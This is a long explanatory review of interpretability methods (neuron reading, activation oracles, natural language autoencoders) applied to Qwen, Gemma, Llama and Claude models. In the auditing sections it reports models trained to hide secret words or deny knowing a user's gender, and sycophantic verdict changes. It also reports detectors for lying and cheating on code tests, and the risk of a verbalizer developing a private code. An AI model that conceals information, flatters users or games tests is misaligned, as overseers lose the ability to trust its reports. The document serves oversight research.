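The best-known finding on Claude 3.5 Haiku is that it plans rhymes ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was active before Claude began the second line, and changing that feature altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

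One study sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that the word fits into. Predicting a future word with a probe meets neither condition.

A simple task tests both. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Its attribution graphs contained features for "accountant" that activated features for saying "an". Switching off such "accountant" features reduced the probability of "an", and multiplying their activations by five often corrected the mistakes of the 4B and 8B models. Freezing all the other features made the effect much weaker,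 so the "accountant" features work largely through intermediate steps and not just because their direction resembles the one for "an".

Rhymes gave a different result. Qwen3-14B rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets, but its graphs showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near end of line" made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to match. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning.

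To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily when completing the altered line. It did about equally well with either line. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

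Nanda's failure to find rhyme planning in Qwen 3.6 27B, using the Jacobian lens, is consistent with this result. Two different methods have now failed to reproduce the Claude result on Qwen, so an error in one reimplementation is a less likely explanation. It is unclear whether model size or something about Qwen is responsible, because Hanna and Ameisen studied only one family, in which planning improved with size. Their automatic search also missed some of the rhyme features, so they may have steered the models only partially. They could not test some of the other Claude findings. For example, unfaithful chains of thought involve tasks that Qwen3-14B and smaller models struggle with.

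### The case for reading neurons directly

Training SAEs and transcoders takes a lot of computing resources. Storing the activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, according to Lindsey and colleagues' post. But every model already has a kind of dictionary in its neurons, the hidden units of its MLPs. Each neuron reads from the residual stream, computes one number, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, all available to anyone who downloads the weights.

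Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed to have several unrelated meanings, which is called polysemanticity. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's 2023 study described another that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The study also rated how interpretable neurons and SAE features were, on a scale that ran to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median SAE feature scored 12.

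In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of the original examples. He argued that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. He suggests that neurons start with one job and later take on related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". A neuron can add or subtract its vector, depending on the sign of its activation, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

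The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The link from "iy" to "do it yourself" is easy to see once someone has watched it happen, but a generous judge could find a link between almost any two topics. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

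Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. From a description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and a description could pass this test while missing a rare second meaning. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

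The sparsity result varies across families. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. The share of neurons needed per token fell with model size in all four dense families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number needed per token rose, from 31,000 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 187,000 in the largest, and from 14,000 to 286,000 in Gemma 3, which is far too many for anyone to read. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert. With that included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although a better way of choosing them reduces this to 12%.

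*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows program, studies what neurons contribute to the output, using the Jacobian lens to read the vectors they write. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

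This figure contradicts Anthropic's earlier findings less directly than it may seem to, because it counts cases rather than neurons and concerns what a neuron contributes at one moment. A neuron that added one concept in a legal text and an unrelated one in a recipe would not count, but an auditor would still need to know both meanings. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for having a single meaning. A neuron can respond to a coherent set of inputs, have a short description or play a single causal role, and may meet one criterion while failing another. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread.

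Shone and Dunlap address two other objections to neurons. The first is that representations change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The second is that models spread each fact over many neurons. They confirm that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but find that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

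Even if the case for neurons holds up, they may not replace SAEs on the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, neurons can show what each MLP adds, but reading everything accumulated in the stream still takes a dictionary or another trained tool. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but were usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

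## Activation oracles on Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Claude

An activation oracle (AO) is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. Researchers don't have to label the parts of an activation, as they do when they break it up using sparse autoencoders or neurons.

The idea comes from LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024. They took activations from a model instructed to behave in a certain way, paired them with questions and known answers, and fine-tuned a second model on the pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes among the method's limitations doubts about how well the learned translation generalises. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a general-purpose version on more varied data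 and tested it on tasks unlike those it was trained on. They made oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and, with colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 3.5. Because one team worked on all four, the paper allows a more direct comparison between Claude and open models than most replications do.

### How an oracle reads an activation

An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. For the open models, Karvonen and colleagues froze the copy's weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer. The copy has the same width as the target, so the target's activations can be inserted into it directly.

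The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token, "?", for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software rescales the activation and adds it to the oracle's own vector at that position:

new vector = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's vector at the placeholder, v is the target's activation, and the bars stand for length. In a toy model with three coordinates, suppose h = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and v = (0, 30, 40), which has length 50. Then v/|v| = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the new vector is (2, 2.8, 4.4). Rescaling keeps only the direction of v, so an unusually large activation adds no more length to the sum than a small one in the same direction.

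LatentQA replaced h with the activation instead of adding the activation to h. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so the researchers switched to addition.

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it.

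1. The auditor gives the suspect model the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and records the activation after layer 18 of 36, at the token that opens the assistant's turn.
2. The auditor writes a prompt for the oracle: "Layer 18: ? What is the secret word in this text?"
3. The oracle processes this prompt through its first two layers, and the software adds the rescaled activation at the first question mark.
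4. The remaining layers run as usual, and the oracle writes an answer, such as "moon".

The oracle never receives the suspect model's prompt or reply, and neither contains the secret word. A correct answer must therefore come from the activation, unless it is a lucky guess.

### Three kinds of training data

The training set for the open models has about a million examples of three kinds:

- **System prompts (64,000 examples).** The target chats under an instruction such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about its tone or behaviour. These examples come from LatentQA.
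- **Classification (336,000).** The target reads a short text, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- **Nearby text (600,000).** The oracle receives activations from a passage and has to write the words that came just before or just after. Like the reconstruction training of NLAs, this needs no labelled data.

The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, 12 for Gemma-2-9B, and 90 on faster GPUs for Llama-3.3-70B. Most research groups could afford this.

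The Claude oracle was trained differently. The team retrained all of its weights, replaced the placeholder's embedding instead of adding to a later vector, and used activations from only one middle layer. In the nearby-text task, it predicted only the preceding words. A difference in scores between Claude and the open models could therefore come from how the oracles were trained rather than from the models.

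### Four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested the open oracles on four tasks in which a model has a hidden property. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original instruct model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies that had the hidden properties.

| Task | Model | What the oracle has to find | Oracle's score | Best earlier activation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
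| Taboo | Gemma-2-9B | the secret word | 21% | 4% |
| User gender | Gemma-2-9B | the user's gender, which the model denies knowing | 97% | lower |
| Secret side constraint | Llama-3.3-70B | an instruction that the model received in code | 59% | 52% |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | the harmful advice in the training data | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The first three tasks come from Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, who had already tried five activation-based tools and five prompting methods on them. Among the activation-based tools, sparse autoencoders worked best on the gender task, and variants of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle-layer activation, worked best on the other two. The best prompting method made the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracles did at least as well as prompting on Taboo and gender,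 but prompting did better on the secret side constraint, according to Anthropic's summary.

In the fourth task, the oracle read the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and an AI agent used its answers to guess what the fine-tuning was about. A score of 2 meant the agent identified the subject, such as finance. Higher scores required the agent to notice that something was wrong with the model, but five of the six models gave almost no misaligned answers outside their subject, so 2 was probably close to the highest achievable score.

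Since the tasks used different models, the table does not show which family is easiest to read.

### Where the families differ

Karvonen and colleagues also ran simpler tests on all four models. One was based on PersonaQA, a benchmark from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Karvonen's team fine-tuned each model on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave it a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The open-model oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The Claude oracle was right 35% of the time.

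The low scores on open models may be due to the targets as much as to the oracles. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. They may not have stored the facts in a form that is available from the name alone.

More varied training data helped most on Qwen. On Gemma and Llama, an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions roughly matched the best earlier activation-based methods on the three secret-keeping tasks. On Qwen3-8B, the same training gave poor results on Taboo and PersonaQA, and adding the other two kinds of data, especially nearby text, improved them greatly. On Claude, the choice of data made no measurable difference to PersonaQA results. The full mixture gave the best score in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. To separate the effects of variety and quantity,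 the team trained two Qwen oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one whose data included nearby text did better on most tests, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compare Qwen and Gemma more cleanly in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They ran the same Taboo test, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples per method, on four oracles trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe. They built the Qwen3.6-27B oracle themselves, the first for a model that mixes linear and full attention. They let the oracle write its answer freely in one condition, and in the other took whichever of the 20 words it gave the highest probability.

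| Target model | Layer read | Free answer | Choice among 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 36 | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 64 | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 of 42 | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 of 62 | 43% | 55% |

Guessing would give 5%. When the oracle answered freely, almost every mistake was a generic word such as "secret" or "password", a word copied from the question, or a blank answer. When it had to choose from the list, the gap between the models shrank from 21 percentage points to 12. Much of the difference between the oracles therefore seems to come from how they write answers rather than how much they can extract from the activations.

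The best layer varied even within a family. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% at half depth and 41% at three-quarters depth, while on Gemma-2-9B it was highest at one-quarter depth. As with the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-72B, testing only the middle layer would have been misleading. Finding the right layer requires test cases with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret may not have.

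### Vague answers, invention and text inversion

The secret-keeping models are artificial, because researchers trained one hidden property into each. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released Qwen3 oracles mainly on the ordinary reasoning of Qwen3-32B, with mostly negative results.

Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to check. Across 77 queries, a judge model rated 49.4% of them as generic. A typical answer said that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. Specific answers were often invented. While Qwen worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that Qwen was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

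Correct answers could also be misleading. Suppose a model stops to correct itself while writing about modular arithmetic, and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected the doubt, or it may have recovered the nearby words from the activation and made a plausible guess. Researchers call the second case text inversion, and it tells an auditor nothing that the transcript doesn't already show. Oracles are especially prone to text inversion because more than half of their training examples have nearby text as the answer.

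Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby text does not give away the answer:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the result of a calculation before Qwen wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.
- **Sycophancy.** Qwen changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to match the user's stated preference, without mentioning that preference in its reasoning. The oracle had to tell these responses from ordinary ones. Its AUC, the chance that a random sycophantic response scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 0.60 at best, where 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe reached 0.77, although they tested it on its own training data, which inflates the figure.
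- **Missing information.** Qwen solved puzzles that either contained or lacked a necessary fact. The oracle read the same neutral phrase in both situations, and gave the same verdict on whether something was missing in 53 of 54 cases.

A failure on such a task counts against the oracle only if the activation contains the answer. The probe suggests that the activations contained the answer for sycophancy, but the other two tasks had no comparable check.

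The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. Given four possible reasons why Qwen was about to change course, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model given only the same few words. However, there were just 15 questions. The oracle also detected when the researchers steered Qwen weakly towards talking like a pirate, before the change was visible in the text.

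### Controls for a correct answer

Researchers can test for text inversion by keeping the words at the selected tokens the same and changing what came before them. If the oracle reads the model's state, its answer should change too. Jakkli and colleagues tried this by editing Qwen's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to reconsider. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a word from just before the selected tokens. The test could not rule out text inversion because the surrounding text could also change. A stricter version would also keep the neighbouring sentences the same, or compare the oracle with a language model that reads them.

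A correct answer can also come from facts already stored in the oracle's weights. Qwen models often withhold facts about topics that are politically sensitive in China, and an oracle made from Qwen contains the same facts. The control is to ask the question without inserting any activation. When Jakkli and colleagues did this for the persecution of Falun Gong, the oracle detected censorship in two of three attempts, compared with one of three when it had the activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control and tasks that rule out text inversion as standard checks.

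Taboo passes both checks, since the word is absent from the text and an oracle without activations cannot do better than chance. Anthropic describes a subtler problem that neither check addresses. A target model may represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion, and an oracle could combine the clues and answer "Irish". The answer would depend on the activation and might be true of the user, but it would misdescribe what the model represents. Testing whether the model had drawn the conclusion itself would require intervening on that model.

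### Sensitivity to the wording of a question

An oracle's answers also depend on the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 as part of their work on NLAs, and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, when testing whether Claude had deliberately given a poor answer, they could ask the oracle why Claude gave that answer or whether it did so out of ethical concern. They think training on a narrow set of questions probably made the problem worse, so the figure may not apply to oracles with more varied training.

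A question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that an oracle's fabrications are harder to recognise than those in an unprompted description, because the oracle can build a plausible story around whatever the question mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which the experimenters asked an oracle twice whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, swapping the order of the two words the second time, and averaged the results.

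This sensitivity affects how to read the scores on the secret-keeping tasks. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and used whichever worked better on a separate set of validation prompts. This is a fair way to measure what an oracle can do, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose the wording this way.

### Better oracles

In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, responded to these criticisms in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They argue that some of the failures came from how the oracles were measured. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, but the probability they give to "Yes" still varies. On a sycophancy task, the original Qwen3-8B oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUC of 0.83. This may not fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and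 colleagues had also reported AUC, on a larger Qwen model and different examples.

The number of activations also affects how well the oracle answers. When it had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when it read the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training of the Qwen3-8B oracle in four ways:

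- **New questions.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 split Qwen's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations.
- **Text from the target.** For the nearby-text task, they used Qwen's own output instead of web pages.
- **More layers.** The oracle received activations from five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, instead of one.
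- **Stronger insertion.** Doubling the size of the added vector raised the score for avoiding invention from 79% to 85%.

The score on the team's new benchmark, AObench, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone accounted for about a third of the gain. The new oracle improved substantially on the benchmark's test with identical words in different contexts. The team still describes the capability gains as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. The most important comparison for monitoring is between the oracle and a copy of the model trained on the preceding text instead of the activations. In an early run, that copy performed about as well as the oracle, though the team considers the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence.

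Asking an oracle several times can filter out some invented answers. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't work. Torrielli and colleagues found that the stated confidence was useless for all four of their oracles, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

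Training an oracle on the model an auditor suspects can make it worse at finding that model's secret, even though this seems like a plausible improvement. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this on Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B. In the clearest case, the oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, far above the earlier Taboo scores, probably because they had trained these models only on the game and often read activations from the models' hints. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word reached 71%, and those trained on a model with the same word reached only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles. They may have learned to ignore it because it was present throughout their training, regardless of the question. For this kind of secret, an oracle trained on the original model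 works better, and an auditor who can download both versions can use one.

Even with newer training, activation oracles do not yet outperform reading the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) compared ways of detecting behaviours such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on code tests in Qwen3.6-27B. An activation oracle had an average AUC of 0.796, while a stronger language model that read only the transcript reached 0.828. The best method, at 0.907, was training Qwen to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, with access to the whole conversation and its own internal computation.

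## Natural language autoencoders rebuilt on four open models

An activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers, and it answers only the questions an auditor thinks to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labelled questions. One language model, the activation verbalizer (AV), turns an activation into a short text, and another, the activation reconstructor (AR), rebuilds the activation from that text alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

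### From activation to text and back

The AV starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector in a few short snippets, and the software replaces the embedding of one special token in that prompt with the activation. The AV then samples an explanation, so the text differs each time, even for the same activation.

The AR is also a copy of the target, but it stops at the layer the activations come from. Its prompt presents the explanation as a summary of some text, and the software takes the AR's activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this activation is the state of a model that has read a description rather than the original text. The AR therefore converts it with a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector).

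Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train both models to minimise

loss = average of |h − AR(z)|²

where h is the activation and z is the AV's explanation of it. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − m|²

where m is the mean activation. Suppose a toy data set has two activations, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). Their mean is (0.6, 0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.64 from it. If the AR returns (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and (0.6, −0.64, 0.48), the squared error is 0.16² + 0.48² = 0.256 for each, and the FVE is 1 − 0.256/0.64 = 0.6. An AR that always returned the mean would score 0. The explained variance that He and colleagues used for their Llama dictionaries divides by the squared length of the activation instead, and would rate the same reconstruction at 74%.

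### Training the two halves

Training was unstable when it started from plain copies of the target. The AV had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word embedding, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, which they call a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine a language model reading each passage and to list the features that model would use to predict the next words. One passage about a Korean purge in 1519 broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's list included the unfinished title and the formal historical chronicle style.

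The AV learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the AR learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Training then continued without summaries, and each step on the open models went as follows:

1. The target processes some text, and the software records a batch of activations.
2. The AV writes a group of different explanations for each activation.
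3. The AR reconstructs the activation from each explanation.
4. Ordinary regression adjusts the AR's weights to reduce the squared error.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the AV's weights to make the explanations with the smallest errors more likely.

The AV and the AR need different training methods because the AV's output is a sequence of words. Gradient descent on the error can train the AR, but the gradient cannot pass back through the choice of words to the AV. For the open models, the team trained the AV with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with the others in its group. If four explanations of one activation have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, GRPO makes the one with 0.2 more likely and the one with 0.4 less likely.

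The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the step count added about the same amount. The final NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

### Why the text stays readable

The loss does not reward readable text, so the two models could develop a code that only the AR can decode. In early runs without the warm start, some AVs drifted into garbled text while the FVE rose. The AV could also copy out the original passage, because the AR is a language model and would compute a similar activation from that passage.

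The warm start gives the AV a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point. The AV cannot copy long passages in full, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer. But a short quotation can be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an AR for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents.

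Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Claude's explanations contained a private code by rewriting them before passing them to the AR. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but condensing also removes content. The explanations became steadily less well written during training.

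### Planning a rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each reading a layer two thirds of the way through the model. They tested the explanations on five tasks with known answers, including inferring a user's gender or occupation. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small. The Opus NLA, for example, improved only from 83% to 86% on one classification task. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the higher scores show that the explanations become more informative, but not that an auditor needs them.

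The rhyme about a carrot shows how researchers can test an explanation by editing it. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which earlier researchers used on Haiku 3.5. At the line break, before Opus wrote the second line, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. It also contained invented details, a common fault in NLA explanations.

The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The AR converted the original and edited texts into activations, and they took the difference:

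Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels errors that both share. They added this vector to Opus's own activation at the line break, scaled to a fraction α of that activation's length:

new activation = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

When α was 0.5 or higher, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were muddled, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA used activations from the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

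Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the choice, but the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Claude's public API.

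Anthropic also used NLAs to find leads during audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the explanations mentioned the language long before Opus used it. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. An audit of a model with a deliberately hidden objective gave more systematic evidence that the method is useful.

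These findings are about Claude. The open-model work described below retrained the autoencoders but did not repeat the rhyme edit. Two other methods had already failed to find similar rhyme planning in Qwen.

### The released models

The open release, which kitft lists in *NLA Models* on Hugging Face, consists of eight models: an AV and an AR for each of four instruction-tuned targets.

| Target | Layer read | AV parameters | AR parameters | FVE on training data |
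|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 8 billion | 5 billion | 0.752 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 of 48 | 12 billion | 8 billion | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 of 62 | 27 billion | 19 billion | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 of 80 | 71 billion | 47 billion | 0.80 |

The FVE figures come from Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, from *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av* and from Featherless' *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a reinforcement learning run on Gemma-3-27B that raised the FVE from 0.38, the value after the warm start, to 0.71. The released version has a higher FVE of 0.763, but that figure was measured on the training data, where scores tend to be better than on new text. The released version may also have trained for longer, or the two figures may use different baselines. The difference of 0.05 between these two figures for the same target is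 as large as the difference between the Qwen and Llama figures in the table.

About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, such as web pages and books. For the open models, half of the activations in the reinforcement learning stage came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and half came from Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Auditors mostly examine chats, so this mixture probably suits them better.

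The team also had to choose what length to scale the activation to before inserting it into the AV's prompt. Each layer adds a vector to the one it receives. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but turns a vector of length 50 by only about one degree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector therefore passes through the AV's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

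They compared different lengths for the inserted activation by fine-tuning AVs on correct summaries and on randomly shuffled ones. The best length gave correct summaries the greatest advantage over shuffled ones. In several open models, this was close to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. Outliers also barely affect a percentile. For activations of length 40, 50, 60, 70 and 3,000, the 75th percentile is 70, while the mean is 644. Letting the model learn its own affine map for the inserted activation worked slightly better in informal tests.

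The AV's reward is still the negative logarithm of the error. The team introduced the logarithm because of Gemma's outliers. With it, halving an error raises the reward by the same amount whether the error falls from 40 to 20 or from 0.4 to 0.2. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered some scores, but made the explanations considerably better written at the same FVE.

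Explanations from the open models tend to be more superficial than Claude's. *Some observations about nla explanations* ran the Gemma-3-12B version on 40,000 tokens, and almost every explanation named the type of document, quoted nearby text, and then described the last token and what might follow it. This format probably comes from the warm start, whose prompt for the open models asked for two or three features, ending with one about the final token. Removing the part about the last token damaged the reconstruction far more than removing both of the other parts. The post suggests that Claude's explanations may be better because Claude is more capable or because Anthropic used a different reinforcement learning algorithm for it.

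Neuronpedia offers the Gemma-3-27B and Llama versions through a browser and an API. Its staff also tried feeding directions from a sparse autoencoder, instead of activations, into the Gemma AV, which sometimes produced a reasonable label for the feature. They call the experiment unscientific and say they cannot explain the result.

### Rebuilds on other models

Since the release, researchers have trained NLAs for several models it did not cover. The largest dense model among these rebuilds is Qwen3.6-27B, which mixes linear and full attention. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, the FVE on held-out text at layer 42 of 64 was 53% after the warm start. It rose to 65.7% after 10 steps of reinforcement learning, 72.6% after 100, and about 78% after 800. The developer reused texts and explanations from an earlier NLA project on Qwen3-8B and recorded new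 activations for them. The developer guesses that the version from step 300 may be the most useful, although later versions had a higher FVE.

A much smaller rebuild went less well. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* describes an NLA at layer 18 of 28, with a warm start on 9,000 documents and summaries from DeepSeek V3 instead of Claude. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.353. Reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward raised it to 0.40, but the AV began to fill in fixed templates such as "Immediate semantic expectations". The developer then gave half the weight to a contrastive reward for reconstructions closer to their own activation than to the others in the batch. With this change, the FVE was 0.382 in one run and 0.362 in a faster one, and the developer judged that both had avoided collapsing into templates. But all 20 sample explanations from the faster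 run begin with the words "Syntactic feature" and a remark about the last token.

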